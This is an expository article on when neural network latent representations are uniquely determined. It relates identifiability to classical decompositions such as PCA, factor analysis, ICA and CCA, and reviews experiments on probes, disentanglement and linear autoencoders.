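# When neural network representations are uniquely determined: parameter restrictions, classical statistical decompositions and interpretability

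## Latent representations, identifiability and the classical decompositions

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers. It passes an input, such as the pixels of an image, through a series of simple steps called layers to produce an output, such as a guess at what the image shows. Along the way, it computes a vector of internal values called its latent representation. Researchers often want to know which entry of this vector tracks the colour of an object, or whether two networks have learned the same thing. An old problem from statistics makes both questions difficult: many different internal vectors can be consistent with exactly the same outputs, so the outputs give no reason to prefer one over another. The study of identifiability concerns when the outputs determine the representation uniquely and, when they don't, how much it can vary.

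### A small network in symbols

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two internal units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function φ:

h₁ = φ(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + b₁)

h₂ = φ(w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂ + b₂)

In matrix form this is h = φ(Wx + b). The vector h is the latent representation, and the map from x to h is the encoder. The constants b₁ and b₂ are the bias terms (the other meanings of "bias" in statistics and machine learning don't apply here). A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

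To reconstruct the input, a decoder maps h to an approximation of it, x̂ = Mh + c. An encoder and a decoder together form an autoencoder. To make a prediction, a head maps h to ŷ = Kh + d, for instance one score for each possible label. The constants c and d are also bias terms. Deep networks have many layers, and Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define each layer's representation as a table with one row per input and one column per unit. A claim about "the" representation of a deep network is therefore ambiguous unless the layer is specified.

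Even this small network has room to vary. Swap the two units, along with their weights and biases, and the output stays the same. Or take any invertible 2 × 2 matrix T and write

Kh = (KT⁻¹)(Th).

A head with weights KT⁻¹ applied to Th makes the same predictions as a head with weights K applied to h. If φ is the identity, the encoder can produce Th by using weights TW and biases Tb. With a ReLU, it usually can't, because Th may have negative entries and a ReLU never outputs them. Which transformations T are possible depends on the details of the model, so most of the theory consists of theorems about particular models.

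### What identifiability means

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the standard definition. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ. The model is identifiable if

P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂,

so that different parameters always give different distributions. This is a property of the model, whatever method someone uses to fit it. It concerns what an unlimited supply of data could settle. A fitting procedure that returns the same answer every time may do so only because of how its programmer broke the ties.

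In their example, a coin lands heads with probability θ. This model is identifiable because we can learn θ from enough tosses. Now suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number z from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reporting heads when z is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. Infinitely many pairs of μ and σ have the same ratio, so we can't identify μ and σ from any number of tosses.

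Fixing σ = 1 in this model makes μ unique, and the model can still reproduce every coin it could before. Fixing μ = 0 instead limits the model to fair coins and leaves σ undetermined. A restriction can therefore remove much of a model's range without making its parameters unique. Even the choice of σ = 1 is only a convention and gives no information about the σ inside the simulator.

Neural networks need a slightly wider definition, because training minimises a loss (a measure of error) that may not correspond to any probability distribution. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, consider all parameter settings that minimise the expected loss. The representation is identifiable up to a class of maps if, for any two of those settings, some map in the class turns one representation function into the other. Their definition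 also allows the two functions to differ by a small error ε after the best map is applied.

### How much remains free

Representations that fit equally well form an equivalence class. The maps that can still take one to another are the indeterminacy, which the definition expresses as "up to a class of maps". Klabunde and colleagues list six groups of maps that researchers commonly allow, the most general being the affine maps. The three middle rows of the table below come from their list. The first row is the indeterminacy that remains in independent component analysis, described below, and the last row goes beyond affine maps to any invertible map. The rows run from the strongest result a theorem can deliver to the weakest, and h and h′ are two equivalent representations.

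| What remains free | Formula | What h and h′ still share |
|---|---|---|
| Order and scale of the entries | h′ = PDh, with P a permutation and D diagonal and invertible | The individual entries, apart from order, sign and unit |
| Rotation (reflections included) | h′ = Qh, with QᵀQ = I | Distances and angles between the vectors of different inputs |
| Invertible linear map | h′ = Th | Everything a linear head without a bias can compute |
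| Affine map | h′ = Th + t | Everything a linear head with a bias can compute |
| Arbitrary invertible map | h′ = g(h) | Which inputs receive the same vector |

Each class contains the one before it, except that the second class, rotations, does not contain all of the first. Permutations and sign flips are special rotations, but stretching a single entry is not a rotation. The third class contains both the first and the second.

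It makes sense to talk about what one particular unit represents only in the first row. Suppose h₁ tracks brightness and h₂ tracks size. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two entries that each mix brightness with size, and if the representation is determined only up to rotation, the mixed version is as valid as the original. A result in the third row is called linear identifiability, meaning that any two optimal representations differ by an invertible linear map.

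Bias terms enter between the third row and the fourth. Shift a representation by a constant vector t, and the head can compensate:

K(h + t) + d′ = Kh + d, if d′ = d − Kt.

A head without a bias has no d′ to offset a shift in the representation, so any shift that would change its output is ruled out. Authors do not always distinguish between the linear and affine rows. Nelson and colleagues, for example, count their "rigid" maps as linear, but these maps include shifts as well as rotations, so they are strictly affine. Centring the representation at zero removes the discrepancy.

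### Weights, representations and the variables behind the data

The weights and biases, the representation function and the representation of the data can each be unique, and a theorem about one may not apply to the others. The weights and biases determine the representation function, since h is calculated from W and b, but the reverse can fail. If x₁ = x₂ in every input the network receives, only the sum w₁₁ + w₁₂ affects h₁, so infinitely many choices of weights give the same representation of the data.

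A network might learn the same h in every training run without recovering the variables that generated the data. For example, if a photograph depends on the position of a lamp and the shape of an object, each entry of h might mix the two in the same way every time. Even perfect knowledge of the generating process may not be enough to recover the variables. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that if the data are a known linear mixture of the variables plus noise, it is impossible to remove the noise completely, and therefore to recover the variables exactly.

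Nelson and colleagues base their terms on this gap. Statistical identifiability means repeated training of the same model yields the same representation up to a simple map. Structural identifiability means the representation recovers the generating variables up to a simple map. They trace the first idea to mathematical statistics and the second to econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have produced the observed distribution. Structural identifiability is stronger, because if every optimal representation matches the true variables, the representations must also match each other.

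A fitted model can be unique without matching the true relationship. For example, when a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship, the best-fitting slope is unique under the usual conditions, and everyone with enough data will find it. The term "statistical identifiability" needs care in this literature, though. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, use it for recovering the hidden factors themselves, and contrast it with recovering the causal relations among those factors.

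### Singular values and principal components

Statisticians worked out to what extent several linear decompositions are unique long before anyone asked the same question about neural networks. When a restricted network computes one of these decompositions, the indeterminacy of its representations is already known.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as

A = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

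where the columns uᵢ of U are perpendicular unit vectors, the columns vᵢ of V are too, and the singular values σᵢ are non-negative and run from largest to smallest. The perpendicularity and the ordering do real work. Without them, a factorization A = LR into two matrices leaves an invertible linear map free, since LR = (LT)(T⁻¹R). With them, very little freedom survives. *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) contains a proof of exactly how little: the singular values are unique, and so are the vectors, except that a group of equal non-zero singular values leaves a rotation free within the group, the same one for U and for V. For a singular value that occurs once, that rotation is a joint change of sign. The identity matrix is the extreme case. All its singular values equal 1, and I = QQᵀ is a valid SVD for every rotation Q.

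Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions along which a dataset varies most. Given N data points xₙ with mean x̄, it takes the covariance matrix and diagonalises it:

C = (1/N) Σₙ (xₙ − x̄)(xₙ − x̄)ᵀ = VΛVᵀ.

The columns of V are the principal directions, and the diagonal entries of Λ are the variances along them, in decreasing order. The representation of a point x is its coordinates along the first k directions, z = Vₖᵀ(x − x̄). An SVD of the centred data table gives the same directions, with variances σᵢ²/N. In network terms, z is the output of a linear encoder whose bias term, −Vₖᵀx̄, subtracts the mean.

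PCA has the same weakness as the SVD. If two variances are equal, the data vary equally in every direction in the plane of those two components, so any pair of perpendicular directions in that plane is as good as any other. PCA then returns randomly rotated axes (Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki, 2024, *σ-PCA*). The problem is easy to miss in software output, because the variances in a finite sample are practically never exactly equal and the program always prints a definite answer. Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, drew 25 independent samples from a circular Gaussian distribution and found that the principal directions were scattered all around the circle.

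Szwagier and Pennec also calculated how close two variances must be before an analyst should stop trusting the directions. They compared a model with two distinct variances against a simpler one with a single shared variance, using a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. With 1,000 data points, the simpler model scores better whenever neighbouring variances differ by less than 21% of the larger one. All but one of the classical datasets they checked had at least one such pair, often among the leading components that scientists tend to interpret. This criterion favours simple models, and others gave thresholds between 10 and 20%. They recommend interpreting the plane that the doubtful directions span, which can still be trusted.

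### Factor analysis and the rotation problem

Factor analysis starts from a story about where the data came from. A few hidden factors z, independent and Gaussian with unit variance, produce the observed variables through a matrix of loadings B, and each observed variable then picks up noise of its own:

x = Bz + ε, with z ~ N(0, I) and ε ~ N(0, Ψ), Ψ diagonal.

Here x has mean zero, and its distribution depends only on its covariance, BBᵀ + Ψ. Now rotate the factors by any Q and rotate the loadings to compensate:

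Bz = (BQ)(Qᵀz), and Qᵀz ~ N(0, I) again

(BQ)(BQ)ᵀ + Ψ = BQQᵀBᵀ + Ψ = BBᵀ + Ψ

The loadings BQ give the same distribution of the data as B. This is called factor rotation, and much of the non-identifiability in neural networks follows the same pattern. It occurs because rotating independent Gaussian factors with equal variance leaves their joint distribution unchanged. PCA avoids the problem by ranking directions by variance, but the factors here all have variance 1 by definition, so variance can't distinguish them.

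One remedy is to restrict B. Moran and Aragam describe an early version, which requires B to be lower triangular with positive diagonal entries, so that x₁ depends only on the first factor, x₂ only on the first two, and so on. Only the trivial rotation preserves this pattern, so the loadings become unique. But the factors now depend on the order of the columns in the table, because the first factor must be the only one that affects the first variable. A less arbitrary restriction requires every factor to have at least two "anchor" variables that depend on it alone, and the analyst need not know in advance which ones they are.

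### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) leaves the loadings alone and changes the assumption about the factors. The model is

x = As,

with A an invertible matrix and s a vector of independent sources, none of them Gaussian. The standard illustration is a set of microphones that each record a different mixture of the same speakers.

The first step is to whiten the data by transforming x linearly until its entries are uncorrelated with unit variance. A then becomes a rotation, which covariances cannot determine. Factor analysis has the same ambiguity, but ICA resolves it by using the shape of the data distribution. For example, two independent sources that are each uniform over an interval fill a square. If the square is turned by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because at the far right corner of the diamond the vertical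 coordinate must be zero. Only the original axes, in either order and with either sign, make the coordinates independent. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a more general intuition. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than its parts, so the directions in which the data look least Gaussian are the unmixed sources.

The order, sign and scale of the sources remain undetermined (the first row of the table above). The theorem allows one Gaussian source, but with two, a rotation also remains undetermined.

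The uniqueness claim depends on two conditions. First, the sources must exist. Nelson and colleagues note that data which did not arise from a linear mixture of independent sources may have no such decomposition, in which case the claim is empty. Second, the mixing must be linear. If x = f(s) for an arbitrary smooth invertible f, independence no longer identifies the sources, as a construction that Darmois published in 1952 shows. For any two variables x₁ and x₂, the conditional probability that x₂ falls below its observed value, given x₁, is a new variable independent of x₁. Since x₁ could be any function of the original data, almost anything can pass for an independent component.

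### Canonical correlations

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two sets of measurements of the same items. Let x and y be the two vectors, both centred, with covariances C₁₁ and C₂₂ and cross-covariance C₁₂. CCA finds the weights α and β that make the correlation between αᵀx and βᵀy as large as possible, then looks for the next-best pair among combinations uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, contrast it with PCA: PCA looks for signal in one table, CCA for signal that two tables have in common. The whole sequence comes from a single SVD, whose derivation appears in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025):

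C₁₁^(−1/2) C₁₂ C₂₂^(−1/2) = UΣVᵀ.

The singular values are the canonical correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, and the weights are αᵢ = C₁₁^(−1/2)uᵢ and βᵢ = C₂₂^(−1/2)vᵢ. The weights inherit the indeterminacy of the SVD, which allows a joint sign change within each pair and a joint rotation among pairs with equal non-zero correlations.

Applying an invertible linear map to x or to y leaves every canonical correlation unchanged, because the same linear combinations remain available. CCA is therefore a natural test of linear identifiability. If two networks receive the same inputs and their representations differ only by an invertible linear map, all the correlations equal 1. The individual pairs are then uninformative, since equal correlations determine them only up to a shared rotation. Klabunde and colleagues report a disagreement about whether a similarity measure should have this invariance. Raghu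 and colleagues defended it because a following linear layer can undo any such map. Kornblith and colleagues objected that when a layer has more units than there are test inputs, all full-rank representations count as equivalent, and that training is itself sensitive to linear maps.

### The views in dispute

Researchers disagree about how far these results carry over to neural networks, and about what a unique representation would be worth.

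Sevetlidis (2026) argues in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* that labelled data constrain only the combination of encoder and head, so they do not uniquely determine the representation. If h gains entries that the head ignores, every prediction stays the same but the representation contains more information. On this account, predictions can establish a property of the representation only if every admissible encoder-head pair that makes those predictions has a representation with that property.

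Others reply that restricting the model removes this ambiguity. Requiring the loading matrix to be triangular does so for factor analysis. For nonlinear networks, Nelson and colleagues prove an approximate result. If the network's outputs are identifiable and the decoder nearly preserves distances, the representation is determined up to roughly a rotation and a shift.

A third group relies on properties of the data and the training task. In ICA, for example, the analyst can assume that the sources are non-Gaussian but can't make them so. Darmois's construction shows that nonlinear ICA is not identifiable in general, but Hyvärinen and colleagues review theorems in which structure over time, or an additional observed variable, makes it identifiable.

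The last view is that uniquely determining a model's parameters does not make them meaningful. The triangular loadings, for example, are unique but depend on the order of the columns. Hyvärinen and colleagues consider it futile to interpret the estimates of a model that isn't identifiable. This makes uniqueness necessary for interpretation, but leaves open whether it is ever sufficient.

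## The view that a network's behaviour does not fix its representation

The case for treating internal representations as arbitrary starts from a piece of algebra. A linear head can compensate for any invertible linear map of the representation, and so can a hidden layer, because it too begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights. Suppose the next layer computes φ(Ah + b). Apply an invertible matrix G to the representation and change the weights from A to AG⁻¹:

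φ((AG⁻¹)(Gh) + b) = φ(Ah + b).

Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the output is the same. The bias b is unchanged, and φ can be any function. Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025) give the argument in this form in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*. They consider invertible linear maps the most important source of ambiguity in representations taken from pre-trained networks.

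### The cancellation in numbers

Let G have rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so G⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The table shows how a network with a two-entry representation processes two photographs, before and after the change.

| | Original network | Transformed network |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of photograph 1 | (3, 1) | (7, 4) |
| Representation of photograph 2 | (1, 2) | (4, 3) |
| Weights of the next layer | rows (2, −1) and (1, 1) | rows (3, −4) and (0, 1) |
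| Weighted sums for photograph 1 | (5, 4) | (5, 4) |
| Weighted sums for photograph 2 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |

The last two rows agree, so nobody could tell the networks apart by their outputs, but the networks differ internally. The second entry is larger for photograph 2 in the original network and for photograph 1 in the transformed one. The angle between the two photographs' representations shrinks from 45 degrees to about 7, which makes the photographs look almost alike. The second unit of the next layer uses both entries in the original network but only one in the transformed network. Someone who inspected only one of the networks could report any of these properties as a finding about how "the" model represents photographs.

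The argument requires that the encoder be able to produce Gh. An encoder that ends in a linear step can, but one that ends in a ReLU usually can't, even when Gh has no negative entries. In the example, the new first entry is 2h₁ + h₂, a weighted sum of two rectified units. This sum bends along two lines in the space of inputs to that layer, while a single rectified unit bends along only one. An encoder that ends in a ReLU can still reorder its units or rescale them by positive factors. So the argument applies in full to representations taken after a linear step, and in a much weaker form to those taken just after a ReLU.

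### Which properties the predictions determine

Sevetlidis extends the argument from linear maps to every way of splitting a predictor f = k∘h into an encoder h and a head k. A fiber is the set of all admissible pairs (h, k) that form the same predictor. The predictor determines a property of the representation exactly when, within each fiber, the property has the same value for every pair.

The proof has two cases. If the value is constant on each fiber, it depends only on f. If two pairs in one fiber have different values, no function of f can return both. The criterion nearly restates the definition of identifiability, but it has a practical use. Anyone who infers a property of a representation from good predictions has to say which alternatives are admissible and check that the property holds for all of them. A good test score is weaker evidence than knowing f itself, since many different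 predictors can have the same average loss.

Adding entries that the head ignores changes no prediction, yet it defeats a long list of properties at once. For any extra information q(x) about the input, let

h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)), k′(u, v) = k(u).

Even if h is compressed, h′ need not be, because q could be a full copy of the image. If h gives a photograph and its mirror image the same vector, h′ loses that invariance when q records which way the photograph faces. If h contains no information about a nuisance variable, such as the background behind an object, h′ contains that information when q is the background.

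The same trick undermines the use of probes, which are small classifiers, usually linear, that researchers train to read an attribute from a frozen representation. Appending the attribute to the representation makes the probe succeed, even though the network's predictions don't use the attribute. A successful probe therefore shows that this representation contains the information, but not that the predictor needs it or that another network with the same predictions would contain it.

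Sevetlidis carried out the construction on trained image classifiers:

| Images and task | Appended information, which the probe then tries to read | Probe before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: is the face smiling? | One of 39 other facial attributes | 0.863 (mean AUC) | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10: which object? | A learned code for image transformations | 59.5% | 79.1% |
| STL-10: which object? | A learned code for image transformations | 57.3% | 70.3% |
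| OfficeHome: which object? | The image's domain | 66.7% | 100% |
| PACS: which object? | The image's domain | 94.9% | 100% |

A domain is a style or source of images. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so 0.5 is chance. Predictions were identical before and after in every case. Appending random numbers to the face representation did not change the probe scores, so the added width does not explain the gains.

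The perfect scores follow from the construction, as Sevetlidis acknowledges. In CelebA, OfficeHome and PACS, the appended values came from human annotations, which a network that receives only pixels might not be able to compute. The scores before the change are more informative about trained networks. The smile classifier received labels only for smiling, yet a linear probe could predict baldness from its representation with an AUC of 0.977 and the dataset's "male" label with an AUC of 0.949. Some of this information may remain from earlier training, because the classifier started from a network pre-trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Either way, training on the smile labels did not reduce the representation to what the task required.

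### Models with matched accuracy

Sevetlidis's other experiment uses networks that came out of ordinary training, so it avoids the objection that nobody appends useless columns to a real network. The task, Waterbirds, is to decide whether a picture shows a waterbird or a landbird, with the background (water or land) as the nuisance variable. All the networks were pre-trained ResNet-18s with a linear head. Sevetlidis trained one set normally and the others with an additional constraint on the representation, using ten random seeds for each method. For each seed, Sevetlidis then picked the constrained network whose validation accuracy and loss were closest to those of the normally trained one.

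| Training method | Test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Probe for background | Shift under transformations | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.7% | 59.0% | 88.7% | 0.387 | 35.7 |
| Narrow bottleneck | 88.3% | 55.2% | 82.1% | 0.278 | 1.9 |
| Noisy (variational) bottleneck | 88.8% | 54.5% | 85.5% | 0.444 | 1.8 |
| Penalty for changing under transformations | 89.0% | 63.1% | 89.3% | 0.326 | 20.8 |
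| Contrastive training with labels | 88.8% | 60.0% | 89.3% | 0.361 | 18.7 |

The effective rank is roughly the number of directions over which the representation spreads its variance. It was about 36 with plain training and about 2 with each of the two bottlenecks, while test accuracy was almost the same. It also varied widely among the plain networks, with a standard deviation of 18.9 across the ten seeds. Although the narrow bottleneck confined the variance to about two directions, a probe could still recover the background from the representation 82% of the time.

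These networks have similar accuracy but make different predictions. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a network handles worst, ranges from 54.5% to 63.1%, though it varies too much between seeds to rank the networks reliably. The experiment shows that accuracy does not determine the representation, which is a weaker result than the theorem about complete predictions. Sevetlidis came closer to the theorem's conditions by looking for networks with nearly identical predictions. Three pairs trained on coloured handwritten digits disagreed on fewer than 2% of inputs. Their representations scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on centred kernel alignment, a similarity index that equals 1 when two representations differ only by a rotation, a shift and an overall scale. Three pairs of face classifiers disagreed on just under 5% of inputs and scored between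 0.91 and 0.92. The index also falls when one representation is stretched more in some directions than in others, so the representations in each pair could still be linearly related.

### Generative models

A classifier discards most of the information in its input, so it is not very surprising that its outputs do not fix its representation. A generative model has to reproduce the whole distribution of the data, so one might hope that its behaviour would fix its representation.

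In the usual setup, the model draws a latent vector z from a fixed distribution called the prior, and a decoder f turns it into data x = f(z) + noise. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains this decoder together with an encoder that estimates z from x. The prior is normally a standard Gaussian, with independent entries of variance 1. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, point out that this model has the same rotation problem as factor analysis, even with a nonlinear decoder, because the decoder's first layer can undo any rotation of z.

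In linear ICA, non-Gaussian sources break the rotational symmetry. They don't break it when the decoder is nonlinear, because the decoder can undo a transformation that mixes the factors but preserves their distribution. To construct one, suppose the factors zᵢ are independent and continuous, and let Fᵢ be the cumulative distribution function of zᵢ. Applying Fᵢ to each factor makes it uniform between 0 and 1, and applying the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function then makes it Gaussian. Rotating the Gaussian factors and reversing the first two steps gives new factors with the same distribution as the originals, but each new factor mixes the old ones.

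For example, two independent factors that are uniform between 0 and 1 can be converted to the Gaussian scale, rotated by 45 degrees and converted back. The point (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0, 0) on the Gaussian scale, so the rotation leaves it unchanged. The point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), rotates to (0.91, 0.91), and returns as (0.82, 0.82). Moving from the first point to the second therefore changes only one of the old factors but both of the new ones. The new factors are still independent and uniform, so their distribution doesn't show that they are mixtures.

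This kind of result is older than deep learning. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that nonlinear ICA always has infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing function, and constructed whole families of them. Their 1999 journal paper contains a theorem that Khemakhem and colleagues restate: for a random vector z of any distribution, even one with dependent entries, there is a transformation g that makes the entries independent standard Gaussians. The construction handles one variable at a time, making each independent of those already done, much as Darmois did for two variables in 1952. Once g exists, the map

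z′ = g⁻¹(M g(z))

leaves the distribution of z unchanged for every rotation M. It follows that no choice of a single fixed prior, however elaborate, makes the latent variables recoverable from x alone when the decoder is unrestricted.

Restricting the decoder can help fix the representation. In *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen says the 1999 article also proposes an identifiable version that strongly restricts the nonlinearity. That version covered two sources and angle-preserving maps, and it still left a rotation undetermined. A restriction can also easily be too strong. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if a smooth mixing function must preserve lengths and angles around every point, only rotations and shifts remain, which makes the model linear.

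### The disentanglement experiments

Around 2017 and 2018, several groups proposed variants of the VAE meant to learn disentangled representations, in which each entry tracks one factor behind the data, such as an object's position or colour. Training used no labels for these factors. Most variants added a penalty that pushed the entries towards independence, in the hope that independent entries would match the true factors.

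Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this hope has no general foundation. Their theorem states that, for any z with at least two independent factors that have a density, infinitely many invertible maps f leave the distribution of z unchanged while making every entry of f(z) depend on every entry of z almost everywhere. The proof transforms z to a standard Gaussian, applies an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries (such as the reflection I − 2vvᵀ for a suitable unit vector v), and transforms back. If a method finds a representation that tracks z perfectly, a second generative model with f(z) as its factors still produces the same data, and the representation is completely entangled relative to that model. A method that receives only x cannot determine which of the two models is the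 true one.

They then tested the methods in practice by training more than 12,000 networks, all with the same architecture and ten latent entries. They ran six methods on seven image datasets, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination, and scored the results with six published measures of disentanglement. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A network trained with a bad setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one trained with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

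Users can't easily tell which training runs were lucky, because the measures of disentanglement require the true factors, which a real user doesn't have. Quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error, correlated too erratically with the disentanglement scores to be useful. Settings that worked on one dataset were not much help on another either. Locatello and colleagues picked the settings that scored best on one dataset and compared them with a randomly chosen network on a different dataset. The picked settings did at least as well only 59.3% of the time when the measure stayed the same. When the measure also changed, the figure was 54.9%, only slightly better than chance. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, adds that the measures do not always agree about which representations are disentangled.

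The theorem and the experiment are consistent, but neither implies the other. The theorem compares models that fit the data equally well, whereas seeds can also give different scores because training gets stuck at different solutions, some of which fit worse. The theorem also rules out only a method that works for every possible generative model, so other methods may still work on real data. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure that well-chosen assumptions can exploit, and they ask researchers to state those assumptions. Khemakhem and colleagues do this when they prove that the latent variables are identifiable, up to simple transformations, if the prior depends in a sufficiently varied way on an additional observed variable such as a class label.

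### Where the argument runs out

These results each exhibit an alternative representation, so they depend on that alternative being available to the network. Appending q(x), for example, requires spare entries, which a network of fixed width may not have. Sevetlidis gives an example of a class in which predictions do determine invariance. The head in this class never maps two different representations to the same output, so the representation is invariant to a transformation exactly when the predictions are. Real classifiers rarely meet this condition, since a head that reduces 512 entries to a couple of scores will normally map many representations to the same output.

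Training may also make some alternatives more likely than others. In the numerical example above, the squared weights of the next layer sum to 7 in the original network and 26 in the transformed one, so a penalty on squared weights could distinguish them. It could not distinguish networks that differ by a rotation, which leaves that sum unchanged. A VAE's training objective, however, can distinguish some rotated models. It equals the log-likelihood of the data minus a term for how badly the encoder approximates the true distribution of z given x. The usual encoder treats the entries of z as independent once x is known, and a rotation can make that approximation worse. Two rotated models with identical data distributions can therefore receive different training scores. Khemakhem and colleagues' proof, which concerns what the data distribution determines, remains correct, but a claim that VAE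 training picks its axes at random would need separate evidence.

Sevetlidis accepts this point and describes initialisation, regularisation and early stopping as selection rules that choose one pair from each fiber. A property that holds because of such a rule belongs to the predictor and the rule together, so we cannot assume it holds under a different training method.

A simpler reply is that researchers usually have a network's weights and can measure its representation directly instead of inferring it from outputs. This establishes what that network contains, but it does not justify assuming that another network with the same behaviour has the same representation, or that the axes of the measured representation are meaningful.

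### A cost in practice

The choice of axes could affect estimates of how well a medical treatment works. Suppose doctors treat severe cases more often, and severe cases also tend to have worse outcomes. A plain comparison of treated and untreated patients then makes the treatment look worse than it is. The standard remedy is to adjust for severity. If severity is visible only in an X-ray, an analyst can pass the X-ray through a pre-trained network and adjust for the resulting representation.

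Schulte and colleagues tested this with 1,024-entry representations of children's chest X-rays and 768-entry representations of film reviews. They simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effect was 2. An X-ray with pneumonia, or a positive review, had a 70% chance of "treatment", compared with 30% for the others, and a lower outcome. They estimated the effect with double machine learning, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of the treatment so that moderate errors in either do little harm. The estimates were unbiased with ordinary linear models but too low with the lasso or random forests.

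Schulte and colleagues attribute the poor results to the choice of axes. The lasso is a linear regression that works well when only a few entries matter, and a random forest averages decision trees that split the data on one entry at a time. They prove that an outcome that depends linearly on only some of the entries loses this sparse form under almost any invertible linear map. An outcome that is a sum of separate nonlinear functions of the entries likewise loses its additive form. An analyst who has only an arbitrary member of the equivalence class therefore has no reason to assume sparsity or additivity. Every invertible linear map does preserve smoothness and the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface on which the representations lie. For the X-rays this was around 12. In a further simulation, where the confounding depended on a five-number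 summary of the representation, double machine learning with a neural network as the outcome model gave reliable confidence intervals, while random forests were again badly biased.

The simulations don't isolate the cause of the bias. A simpler estimator that models only the outcome was also biased on the film reviews, even with ordinary linear regression, which is unaffected by the choice of axes. And "almost any" linear map means one drawn at random, whereas the maps that training produces may not be random. A demonstration by Schulte and colleagues hints at this. They fitted a linear classifier to latent features, then repeatedly rotated the features at random, and the number of non-zero coefficients went up. The original axes were better suited to a sparse description than random ones in this case, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one set of axes is as good as any other.

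## Restricting a linear autoencoder until it performs principal component analysis

In a linear autoencoder, as in the networks above, we can apply an invertible linear transformation to the encoder's output and undo it in the decoder without changing the reconstruction. But this network's loss is simple enough to minimise by hand, so we can add restrictions one at a time and calculate how each affects the representation.

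The encoder is h = Wx and the decoder is x̂ = Mh, at first without biases. The input has d entries and h has k, with k smaller than d. Training minimises the mean squared error:

L(W, M) = (1/N) Σₙ ‖xₙ − MWxₙ‖².

### The optimum fixes only a subspace

Every reconstruction lies in the subspace spanned by the columns of M. The point of that subspace closest to x is the perpendicular projection of x, so the best product MW is a projection matrix P. By Pythagoras, the loss is then the mean squared length of the data minus the mean squared length of the projections. The second quantity equals the trace of PS, where

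S = (1/N) Σₙ xₙxₙᵀ.

The trace is largest when the subspace contains the k eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues. If these are the columns of Vₖ, the optimal product is VₖVₖᵀ, and the optimal weights are

W = TVₖᵀ, M = VₖT⁻¹, for any invertible T.

So the reconstruction function is unique (if the kth eigenvalue is larger than the next one), but the representation h = TVₖᵀx is unique only up to an invertible linear map.

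Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved this and described the rest of the loss surface. The gradient also vanishes when the subspace contains some other set of k eigenvectors, but those points are saddles. Suppose the subspace includes an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 and omits one with eigenvalue 4. Tilting the first towards the second by a small amount ε reduces the loss by 3ε²/(1 + ε²). A similar tilt reduces the loss at every such saddle, so every local minimum is a global one.

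They expected training to produce a T that looked "rather 'random'". They thought this was the main reason earlier simulations had not revealed the connection to PCA, because the work seemed to be spread evenly over the hidden units.

### What the biases do

With biases, the reconstruction is M(Wx + b) + c = MWx + a, where a = Mb + c. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to a to zero gives a = x̄ − MWx̄, and therefore

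x − x̂ = (I − MW)(x − x̄).

This is the error of a bias-free autoencoder on centred data. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, give this derivation. The optimal subspace is now the one spanned by the top eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C, as in PCA. Without biases, the relevant matrix is

S = C + x̄x̄ᵀ,

and the network computes a truncated SVD of the uncentred data table. The two agree in general only if the data have mean zero.

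Take two equally likely points, (2, 1) and (2, −1), and a single latent entry. The mean is (2, 0).

| | Without biases | With biases |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant matrix | S, with rows (4, 0) and (0, 1) | C, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Direction of its top eigenvector | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Latent value of (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Latent value of (2, −1) | 2 | −1 |
| Reconstructions | (2, 0) and (2, 0) | (2, 1) and (2, −1) |
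| Mean squared error | 1 | 0 |

The bias-free network spends its only latent entry on the mean, which is the same for both points, so its representation can't separate them.

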